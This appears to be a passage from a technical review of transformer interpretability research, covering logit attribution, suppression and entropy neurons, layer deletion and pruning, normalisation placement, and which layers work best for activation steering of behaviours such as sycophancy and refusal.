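Some attention heads do make a substantial direct contribution to the output. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied copy a token straight to the output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes another case, in a model trained on a puzzle about placing digits in columns and boxes. Some of the model's middle-layer heads lower the logit of a digit that already appears in a column and raise the logits of missing digits. Oskin's figures cover ordinary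 text and combine all twelve heads in a layer, so they could hide the effect of a head that matters only at certain positions.

### Added late or rotated into place

A tuned lens often recovers the final token at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. This could be because the last layers rotate an existing representation of the answer until it lines up with the read-out directions, or because they add a new vector along those directions and leave the old content in place. A decoder can't distinguish between these explanations, because its only input is the resulting state.

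Oskin compared the hidden states at either end of layers 8–11, the last four. The comparison uses an orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the rotation R that brings one set of vectors X as close as possible to another set Y, by minimising

‖XR − Y‖

The best rotation accounted for 0.38 of the change. By a related measure, 64% of the final state was at right angles to any rotation of the earlier one. The states also grew 1.74 times longer, which a rotation can't cause. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the fit returned 1.00.

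A single rotation for every position might miss rotations that apply only to particular tokens, so Oskin fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types. Even for function words and punctuation, the strongest candidates, the rotation explained only 20% of the change on average, and 50% in the best single case from any run.

The evidence favours addition, as the architecture would suggest. A layer can only add to the stream, so to rotate a state by 90° it would have to write a vector 1.4 times as long as the state, to cancel the old direction and supply the new one. The test leaves out some kinds of translation. A linear map that stretches some directions and shrinks others is not a rotation, and the test could count much of its effect as new content. The tuned lens makes corrections of this more general kind.

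A layer can also add a new vector to the residual stream without adding new information. In the earlier toy model, layer 3 does this when it writes the name, because layer 1's mark already determines the answer. Oskin's geometry is therefore compatible with Lombardo and colleagues' view that late layers convert a leading candidate into readable form.

The profile is limited in what it can show about auxiliary losses, because the final feed-forward layer computes its third of the logit from the state it receives. A loss attached at layer 4 could change that contribution a great deal without training the final layer.

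### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

In an earlier paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated each feed-forward neuron's output as an update to the model's distribution over tokens. They found that the neurons' output vectors often promote tokens that share a recognisable concept. By controlling these updates, they reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

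Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that some neurons suppress tokens rather than promote them. They took five 24-layer GPT-2 medium models, trained from different random seeds, and multiplied every neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

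Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway up the model, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. All five GPT-2 models showed this pattern. GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, which might have caused the pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

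The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from becoming overconfident. If so, Geva and colleagues' account would need a second step, in which the final layers moderate what earlier layers have promoted.

These counts come from the weights alone, so a neuron that is rarely or only weakly active counts as much as any other. They show where such neurons are, but not how much they add to a given prediction. That may explain why prediction neurons appear from the middle of GPT-2 medium, while the feed-forward outputs in Oskin's study turn towards the answer only in the last four layers. The models' different depths may also contribute.

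*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) later tested whether suppression decides between rival tokens, using 100 pairs of passages per model that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. The losing token received a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs. It lost because the winner received more, typically by three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that most strongly promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight components that pushed the loser down made it the prediction in only 8–26%, and Oskin concludes that removing them would have helped any other token just as much. Suppression neurons may therefore adjust confidence more often than they decide which token wins.

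### Confidence neurons and the final normalisation

Some neurons change the output while contributing almost nothing to any logit. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output weights were among the largest in the model, although weight decay penalizes large weights, and its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron. When they raised its activation, the model's probabilities spread out, but the rank of the correct token barely changed.

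Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these entropy neurons operate. The unembedding of GPT-2 small almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, which makes the final state longer. The final normalisation then divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logit differences.

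Suppose the final state has length 10 and the leading token is 4 logits ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 0.98. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to the state and to both read-out directions, so it contributes nothing directly to either logit. But the state's length grows to √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so normalization reduces the lead to 4 × 10/12.5 = 3.2 and the probability to 0.96.

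To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured the change in loss both with s free to vary and with s fixed. Fixing s made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

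The entropy neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. When a 100-token sequence was repeated, GPT-2 small became very confident on the second pass, and one entropy neuron became more active. Fixing that neuron's activation at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

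Stolfo and colleagues identified a second type, called token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. These neurons do act through the logits, so attribution can detect them.

### How large the errors in attribution are

Fixing s also affects the results for ordinary components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They measured the true effect by subtracting a head's write from the final state and normalising again. On average, attribution differed from the true effect by 49% of the true effect's size (confidence interval 30–66%).

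A little algebra shows why the error can be so large. Let l be a token's logit, c a component's attributed contribution to it, and r the old scale factor divided by the new one. Without biases, removing the component leaves a logit of r(l − c), so the true direct effect is

l − r(l − c) = c + (1 − r)(l − c)

If c is 0.1 and l is 15, a change of only 0.3% in the scale produces an error of 0.045, almost half of c. But r is the same for every token, so attribution still predicts the correct ranking of tokens after a component is removed and is wrong only about the gaps between their logits. It is therefore more reliable for identifying which token a write promotes than for estimating the model's confidence.

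Baroni and colleagues then removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing each varying scale with a constant during fine-tuning. The error necessarily fell to zero because nothing depended on s any more. In GPT-2 medium, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect. The model also became overconfident, although the researchers doubt that the neurons' loss of effect fully explains this.

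Attribution can also be misleading when later layers erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this in a 4-layer model, where later components remove the output of a first-layer head. Suppose an early head contributes +3 to a token's logit as a by-product of passing information along, and a later layer contributes −3 by removing what the head wrote. Attribution shows one component promoting the token and another suppressing it, although together they have no effect on the output.

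### Cancellation and larger models

Cancellation also makes shares of a logit harder to interpret. If three layers contribute +9, −8 and +1, the third supplies half of the total, although the other two contributions are much larger in size. In the later paper, Oskin measured this cancellation among single neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output) in the 12-layer model. For a typical confident prediction, the contributions against the chosen token added up to 20 times the net contribution. Ranked by contribution, the top 53 of the 46,080 components added up to 90% of the net total, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total with signs ignored. The final feed-forward layer's one-third share is also a share of the net logit.

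A component's contribution to a token's logit also doesn't predict how much the logit will fall when the component is removed. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors, the logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount attribution predicted, because the remaining components' outputs changed.

The largest contributors are also not enough by themselves. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could still produce the same token with every other component at that position set to zero. The typical set had eight components, but the eight largest contributors produced the token for only 7% of predictions. Many of these contributors depend on components that contribute little directly. Between a quarter and a third of the components in the successful sets were attention channels, even though attention adds almost nothing to the answer's logit. The search used the known answer to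 choose the sets, and they are not unique circuits, because other sets often worked too.

Oskin repeated the analysis on twelve models trained by other groups, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The typical successful set had 2 to 16 components, and the largest models were at the lower end. Across all eighteen models in the paper, the contributions against the chosen token were typically seven times the net contribution.

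Those figures count components but don't break them down by layer. The closest layer-by-layer comparison at that size is McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, whose early layers also contributed almost nothing directly to the output.

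## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or disturbed

Attribution adds up what each layer contributes to the prediction, but it can't show whether the model would have made the same prediction without that layer. To find out, researchers remove layers, reorder them or alter the hidden states passed between them, then measure how much the output changes.

### Deleting or swapping a single layer

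Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested every layer of four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They either skipped a layer, passing its input straight to the next one, or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, they compared the altered model with the original on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection also used to train Pythia.

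Models with a layer deleted or swapped kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, and models with more layers kept more. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the output and spread the probabilities over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping did less harm than deleting, as one might expect, since both swapped layers still add their output to the residual stream.

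Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the second layer receives raw token embeddings, which it never got as input in training. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 held up better than Pythia because its layers have fewer parameters and because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and may encourage redundancy. Deeper models may also have an advantage partly because each layer is a smaller share of the stack, 2% in a 48-layer model compared with 8% in a 12-layer one.

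### Four proposed stages

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that transformers work through four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is very sensitive, and early attention stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probes improve with depth, but logit lens predictions hardly do |
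| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, prediction neurons appear and the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away features that no longer help and settle the final distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

The deletion results separate the two ends of the stack from the middle, and the swaps provide some further evidence for the boundary halfway up. In the first half of Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, a feed-forward sublayer that ran one place early produced an output closer to the usual output of the sublayer it displaced than to its own. In the second half, feed-forward sublayers produced much the same vectors wherever they ran, and those vectors were nearly orthogonal to their neighbours' outputs. Duplication among the later layers therefore doesn't seem to explain why the models can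 tolerate losing them.

Lad and colleagues also repeated layers instead of removing them. Running a block of five layers twice lowered the entropy of the output when the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. These results fit the idea of sharpening, but in Curth and colleagues' family stories, the distribution usually became more spread out in the final layers. The final layers may sharpen the distribution or spread it out, depending on how confident the model already is.

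Lad and colleagues say that the stage boundaries are approximate and that several stages can overlap within one layer. Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, can help test how general the stages are. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used a three-stage version of the scheme and found that these models often repeat the full series of stages in each loop. Huginn-0125 was an exception. It normalises the residual stream itself at every layer, and its attention was spread across tokens in a pattern that did not match any ordinary model they knew of.

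### Removing many layers at once

Engineers want to know how many layers they can drop to make a model cheaper to run, which they call pruning. A common approach is to remove the layers that change the hidden state least. *ShortGPT*, a pruning method from 2024, scores each layer by its Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as one minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output:

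BI_k = 1 − average of (h_(k−1) · h_k) / (‖h_(k−1)‖ ‖h_k‖)

*ShortGPT* (2024) scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state, with zero meaning no change. Removing low-scoring layers cut about a quarter of a model's parameters while keeping up to about 90% of its performance.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. For each block size, they chose the starting layer that gave the smallest angle between the hidden states entering and leaving the block. In some runs they repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on web text, which they call healing.

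On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed nearly flat as the removed block grew, then fell sharply to chance. The fall came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing raised these thresholds only slightly. In most models, the best block to remove was deep in the stack but excluded the last layer, whose output differed greatly from its input. A simpler method, which removed the deepest layers except the last and then healed the model, worked almost as well.

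Pruning looks more harmful when measured by next-token loss. Without healing, the loss rose to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily as soon as any layers were removed. Any amount of pruning also lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage.

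Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers store knowledge and that deep layers matter for reasoning. The choice of test could explain some of the difference. A multiple-choice answer stays right as long as the correct letter remains the most probable of the four, however much the probabilities shift. A worked maths solution requires the model to generate many tokens in a row. If a pruned model kept 95% of its top predictions, independently at each position, it would reproduce a 100-token solution exactly only 0.6% of the time. This can't explain the whole difference, because many of the changed tokens would be harmless and HellaSwag requires no long answer. But the loss results show that removing deep layers worsens next-token prediction even where exam scores stay level.

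Some of the attention that pruning removes may do very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* finds that heads attending mostly to the start-of-text marker are concentrated in deeper layers. Removing these heads left accuracy close to its original level.

### Similar hidden states and interchangeable layers

Block Influence and the angle measure compare hidden states, so a small change that strongly affects the output can score low on both. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) instead compares layers by their effect on the output. Its replacement test overwrites one layer's weights with another's, and its interchange test swaps the positions of two layers. Both tests measure the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions.

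On Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, removing the layer chosen by a standard measure of similarity between hidden states (layer 7) raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one chosen by the interchange test (layer 17) raised it by 2.5%. When three layers were removed, the increases were 24.3% with the similarity measure and 10.2% with the interchange test. The interchange test was also several times safer than the replacement test as a guide to pruning this model, but the two did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B. In two Pythia models, the gap between the tests grew during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

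Garcia also tested all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. Nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs lay between the fifth and ninth layers. The paper describes the first and last layers as highly specialised, but it also counts the last two layers as a similar neighbouring pair, so only the first layer clearly stands out.

Which layers appear redundant also depends on the purpose of the pruning. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that language-model studies often find redundancy in the middle-to-late layers. It adds that Kim and colleagues found different redundant layers in the same Llama and Qwen models when they changed the objective used to calibrate the pruning. Calling a layer redundant therefore means little unless you also name the model, the test and the score.

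### Late layers and the current token

Deleting a layer can affect the prediction at the current position, what later layers compute, and predictions later in the text. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these effects separately, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and on ten random GSM8K problems. They repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models.

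They began with the length of each layer's write relative to the stream it joins:

‖a_k + m_k‖ / ‖h_(k−1)‖

This ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. For much of the first half, writes pointed partly against the existing stream, as if erasing some of it, then switched to pointing mostly along it at the depth where the ratio dropped. Csordás and colleagues warn that this measure of direction misses any new features a layer writes while it erases old ones.

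They then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's write changed. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts to catch layers that matter only occasionally. Even by this measure, skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the layers after it, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers seem to correct the prediction without building on each other's results.

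In a further test, they skipped a layer only up to a certain position and measured the effects only at later positions, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, and it changed later predictions much less than skipping a first-half layer did. The architecture explains part of this, since information written at layer 70 can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80. The sharp change around layer 40 suggests that training also contributes.

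Skipping second-half layers has a much smaller effect on predictions at later positions, but nearly all the layers matter for the token the model is about to produce. This difference explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. The abstract reports the smaller effect for "output predictions" without limiting it to later positions, while the main text describes the second-half layers as equally important to the output.

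Csordás and colleagues interpret the second half of the model as refining the probability distribution. This is consistent with their logit lens results, in which predictions began to approach the final ones at the same depth where the layers stopped affecting later tokens. The researchers consider this a wasteful use of half the model, because many tasks depend only on the top few tokens. For next-token prediction, however, a more accurate distribution directly lowers the training loss.

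They also trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen2.5-14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. But Lombardo and colleagues found that the late phase in this model family spans about the same number of layers in deeper models. Both could be true, because a comparison across all layers might not reveal a difference of a few layers near the top.

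### Why late writes change the stream less

Each sublayer in a pre-norm model receives a normalised input, so at the start of training the vectors that sublayers add to the residual stream have about the same expected length at every depth, while the stream itself grows with depth.

Suppose the embedding and every layer's write have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. After three layers the stream has length √4 = 2, so the fourth layer turns it by about 27° and has a Block Influence of 0.11. After 63 layers the stream has length 8, so the 64th layer turns it by only 7° and has a Block Influence of 0.008, even though it writes an equally long vector. Training could compensate with larger weights in the later layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. The effect doesn't depend on training. In randomly initialised looped models with pre-norm,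 Blayney and colleagues found that the stream could grow until each layer hardly changed its direction.

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, traced the consequences for training. Let F be what a sublayer computes and σ the standard deviation of the entries in the vector being normalised. Under simplifying assumptions, the derivative of normalisation is close to 1/σ times the identity matrix I. With F′ for the derivative of F, the derivative across one sublayer is then roughly

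pre-norm: I + F′/σ

post-norm: (I + F′)/σ

As the stream grows in a pre-norm model, σ grows too and the derivative approaches I, so the sublayer passes its input on almost unchanged. In a post-norm model, which normalises the stream after each sublayer, the factor 1/σ also shrinks the part of the signal that bypasses the sublayer. These factors multiply over many layers, so little of the gradient reaches the early layers.

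The pre-norm formula also helps explain why deleting a late layer barely disturbs the next ones. Removing a write of a given size changes their normalised input by an amount proportional to 1/σ. But a late write can still affect the output a great deal if it points along a read-out direction, because the final normalisation divides early and late writes by the same number.

If the placement of normalisation determines which layers can be removed, those layers should be in different positions in pre-norm and post-norm models. Li and colleagues compared the pre-norm LLaMA2-7B with the post-norm BERT-large, then trained two small LLaMA-style models that differed only in where they normalised.

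| Model | Normalisation | Layers that cost little to remove |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 32 layers | Pre-norm | Deep layers, especially around 20 to 30 |
| BERT-large, 24 layers | Post-norm | Mainly the first half |
| 130 million parameters, 12 layers | Pre-norm | Most layers after the first |
| 130 million parameters, 12 layers | Post-norm | The first eight |

Removing either of two early layers in BERT-large even improved its score slightly. BERT alone is a weak comparison with LLaMA2, because it fills in missing words using the text on both sides and the researchers tested it on a different task. The two small models avoid these problems. Their perplexities were almost the same, 26.78 with pre-norm and 26.95 with post-norm, although their removable layers were in different parts of the stack. Evidently a model can predict the next token about equally well with either arrangement, at least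 at this size.

Li and colleagues conclude that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers, a strong claim to base on one controlled pair. Their remedy, Mix-LN, uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. It lowered perplexity from 26.78 to 26.07 at 130 million parameters, and from 18.65 to 18.18 at one billion. Using post-norm in every layer wasn't practical, because models with 250 million or more parameters failed to train that way.

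### Self-repair

A small effect after deletion can also mean that other layers compensated for the missing one, as they partly did when McGrath and colleagues deleted attention layers. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single forward pass, without the training that healing involves, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

Let D be the deleted layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit, and R the total change in later layers' contributions after the deletion. With the scale of the final normalisation held fixed,

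fall in the answer's logit = D − R

Suppose layer 28 contributes +2.0 and layer 31 normally contributes −0.8, because its suppression neurons respond to a very confident prediction. Without layer 28, the prediction is less confident and layer 31 contributes only −0.1. R is then 0.7 and the logit falls by 1.3, which understates layer 28's normal contribution by about a third. A later layer could also increase its support for the answer, for instance if one of its heads copies a name that an earlier head would usually have supplied. The final normalisation can also offset part of the loss, since removing a layer's output often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller norm enlarges the remaining differences between logits.

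None of this requires a dedicated backup system, since layer 31 in the example applies the same function as before to a different input. R can also be negative if later layers depended on the deleted layer's output, as layer 3 did in the earlier toy model.

Self-repair makes the effect of deleting one layer a poor measure of what that layer normally does. If either of two layers can supply the answer, the model fails only when both are deleted, so testing them one at a time would make both look useless. The sudden collapses on MMLU may partly reflect this kind of redundancy. Lad and colleagues likewise suggest that residual connections let a model form many short parallel paths whose outputs combine like votes, so losing one rarely changes the result. Holding the later layers' writes at their original values prevents the compensation, but it also prevents the harm to later layers that needed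 the deleted one, so only the direct effect is measured.

### Turning attention values towards the read-out

Deleting a layer removes everything it does at once, but a smaller disturbance can test which property of a hidden state matters. Oskin used such a disturbance in the 12-layer models of the previous section to test the proposal that attention's writes avoid the read-out because averaging predictions across positions would blur them.

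He took the value vectors, which each head averages, and turned them slightly towards the read-out. For comparison, he turned them by the same amount in random directions. The figures are averages over the five successful models, with four random rotations per model.

| Rotation | Damage compared with a random rotation | The same without mixing across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times (38–82 across models) | 1.05 times |
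| 20° | 84 times (71–107) | 1.14 times |

In the last column, each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average. The direction of the rotation then made almost no difference, which supports the idea that the mixing causes the damage.

These ratios compare two increases in loss, so a high ratio at 10° doesn't mean that the turn destroys the model. A small random rotation may do so little harm that even a modest increase in loss is many times larger. At 40°, where any rotation does serious damage, the ratio fell to 16. The control may also be weak. The direction of a small rotation may make little measurable difference if the model's loss is already high because stopping the mixing deprived it of information it needs from other positions.

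Feed-forward sublayers don't mix positions, so blurring can't directly explain why their writes also stay away from the read-out for most of the stack. Oskin proposes that these sublayers read from and add to the same off-axis content that attention uses. The rotation test covers only the values that attention mixes, so it doesn't test this explanation.

### Direction and length in late layers

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, changed hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models did calendar sums, such as finding the month four months after May. The models answered 70–95% of the 144 prompts correctly when the researchers considered only the logits of the twelve months.

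To change an input, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for one starting month from the average for another and added the difference at the position of the month's name. This moved the prediction towards the new answer when they added it in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. To change the output directly, they calculated a similar difference between prompts with different predicted answers and added it at the last position. This worked in roughly the last third of the layers, from about layer 22 in the 32-layer Llama model.

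The switch probably marks the depth at which the relevant information reaches the last position, as in Curth and colleagues' copying test with family stories. If a change at the end of the prompt is made before that depth, later layers can still read the original month and overwrite the change.

Haim and McNamee then tested the direction and length of the hidden state separately. When they gave the last position the average direction for another answer but kept its original length, the prediction still shifted in the late layers. None of the length-only changes they tried shifted it at any layer. In a separate analysis of 1,000 Wikipedia sequences per condition, the angle between two late hidden states tracked how different their predictions were, while the ordinary distance between them did not. Haim and McNamee conclude that late layers encode the prediction in the direction of the hidden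 state.

The architecture makes part of this result unsurprising. These models divide the final state by its length before applying the unembedding, so rescaling the state after the last layer does not change the output. Rescaling it earlier only changes its size relative to what later layers add. The paper's explanation, that length controls how sharp the output distribution is, leaves out this final normalisation.

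The direction-only change also failed at the input words in every layer. Its failure at the interval (the "four" in "four months") is hard to explain. The text before the interval is the same in every prompt, and later words can't affect earlier hidden states, so every prompt with the same interval has the same hidden state at that word. Adding the difference between averages therefore turns one interval's state exactly into the other's. The direction-only change gives a vector that differs only in length, and length alone seemed not to matter. This failure is therefore weaker evidence about early layers than the success at the last position is about late ones, and that success comes from a single task.

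## Steering and editing trained models: the case for late layers and its limits

Haim and McNamee could change the month a model predicted by altering the hidden state at the last position, but only in roughly the last third of the layers. Results like this suggest that anyone who wants to change a model's output should act near the end of the stack. The argument has four premises:

- Late layers write the answer.
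- A change in late layers affects the answer most directly.
- Few layers remain that could compensate for the change.
- The computation in earlier layers stays intact.

Experiments on trained models can test this argument. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, and editing changes some of the weights, usually to replace a fact. Both leave the other weights unchanged, so the results don't depend on how other layers would adapt during training.

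### How well the premises hold

Late layers write the answer in the sense that they contribute to it directly, as in Oskin's 12-layer models. What they write depends on the state they receive, so changing that state in earlier layers also changes the answer.

The premise about directness is easy to misread. Suppose we add a vector x, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream after layer k. With the scale factor s of the final normalisation held fixed, the direct effect on the logit of token v is

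α · u_v · (γ ⊙ x) / s

where u_v is the token's read-out direction and γ is the learned gain. The layer number k doesn't appear in the formula, because x stays in the running sum until the end (a later layer can cancel it, but that counts as an indirect effect). The same vector therefore has the same direct effect after layer 5 as after layer 30. After layer 5 it also has indirect effects through many more layers, which may strengthen the direct effect or oppose it. Acting late makes the result easier to predict, but not necessarily larger.

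Later layers can partly repair a disturbance, so editing a late layer has the advantage of leaving few layers to undo the change. But later layers can also build on a change, as they did when Haim and McNamee altered the state at the month's name in an early layer.

Changing a late layer leaves earlier layers intact at that position, because information only moves up the stack. This helps preserve the model's other abilities, but it doesn't help change what the model knows. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared edits to different layers of Gemma3, which processes images as well as text. Edits to the last three layers produced the new answer almost as reliably as edits to layers chosen by causal tracing, a method explained below (94.8 against 95.2). They did worse on a fine-grained test of whether the edit generalised (70.9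 against 75.0) and slightly better on the matching test of whether other answers stayed the same (19.8 against 17.4).

### What a late change can't reach

A hidden state can influence later positions through attention, and each layer's attention reads only the states that the layer below produced. A change after layer k at position t can therefore reach position t + 1 only through the attention in layers k + 1 to L. In a 32-layer model, that leaves 24 layers for a change after layer 8, two for a change after layer 30, and none for a change after layer 32.

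The only other route is the token the model produces, which becomes the next input and passes through every layer. This can have a large effect on the rest of the text, but it carries only the identity of one token. Suppose a model is about to answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and a change after the last layer makes it answer "Rome" instead. The next position receives "Rome", but attention still reads the unchanged states of the question, including any information about the tower and Paris that led to the original answer. The model may continue as if Rome were right, or it may correct itself.

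Steering at every position doesn't remove this limit. By the formula above, adding x after the last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a bonus or penalty that varies between positions only through s. This could make a model write "sorry" more often, but it can't target harmful requests, because x does not depend on the request. A vector added at an earlier layer can affect harmful requests selectively, because later layers combine it with the context.

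In trained models, the effect of changing a layer on later positions weakens well before the last layer. In Csordás and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half affected later positions much less than skipping one in the first half.

### Which layers work best for steering

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a steering vector from pairs of opposed answers to the same question. One answer in each pair shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other does not. The vector for layer k is the average difference between the two hidden states:

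x_k = average of (h_k⁺ − h_k⁻)

Adding x_k should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting x_k should make it less likely. Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues linked refusal to a single direction in the residual stream and changed how often models refused by manipulating that direction.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the best layer for steering in four chat models, testing seven behaviours in each. Every test question offered two answers, and the score was the probability the model gave the answer that matched the behaviour. Raj added and subtracted the steering vector at every layer, then tried eight strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. The table numbers layers from 0.

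| Model | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer for steering depended more on the model than on the behaviour. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours: refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, short-sighted choice of rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. The best layer was never in the last quarter of the stack for any behaviour in any model.

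Late layers did not do well here, even though the score depends on the model's immediate choice between two answers. The fixed-bonus argument probably explains why. The letter of the matching answer varies between questions, so a bonus for A raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. To raise the score on both kinds of question, the vector has to act before the model converts its choice into a letter.

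Another possible explanation is the size of the steering vector relative to the hidden state. Hidden states grow with depth, exponentially in every model that *Angular Steering* (2025) tested, so the same vector disturbs the next layer's input much less near the top. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found signs of this in Gemma-2 models, using steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many simpler features. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steerability collapsed at layer 24 of 26, which the paper attributes to the larger hidden states. In the 9-billion-parameter model, most features at layer 36 of 42 would have needed a larger steering vector than any tested.

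Raj's main search did not scale the steering vector to the size of the hidden state at each layer, but a separate experiment did. It used vectors 20% as long as a typical hidden state at seven depths, from 0.25 to 0.75 of the way through the stack, and measured how much steering one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and 0.006–0.016 at the other depths. The advantage of the middle layers is therefore unlikely to come from vector strength alone, although the experiment measured side effects rather than the intended effect and did not test the last quarter of the stack.

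Other work finds more variation between behaviours. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) restricted steering vectors to low-curvature directions and chose the layer where steering least often pushed the output the wrong way. The percentages are the rates of this failure.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | layer 21 (0%) | layer 16 (50%) | layer 15 (47%) |
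| Sycophancy | layer 14 (50%) | layer 14 (25%) | layer 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | layer 10 (36%) | layer 20 (63%) | layer 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | layer 20 (71%) | layer 10 (31%) | layer 8 (25%) |

According to the paper, steering works best in the middle layers for sycophancy and in the middle to late layers for sentiment, with no consistent pattern for toxicity or refusal. Even at the best layer, steering failed at least half the time in six of the twelve cases. Steering refusal in Mistral models worked best at layer 8 in this paper but somewhere in layers 13–15 in Raj's. The best layer evidently depends on how researchers build the steering vector and score the result.

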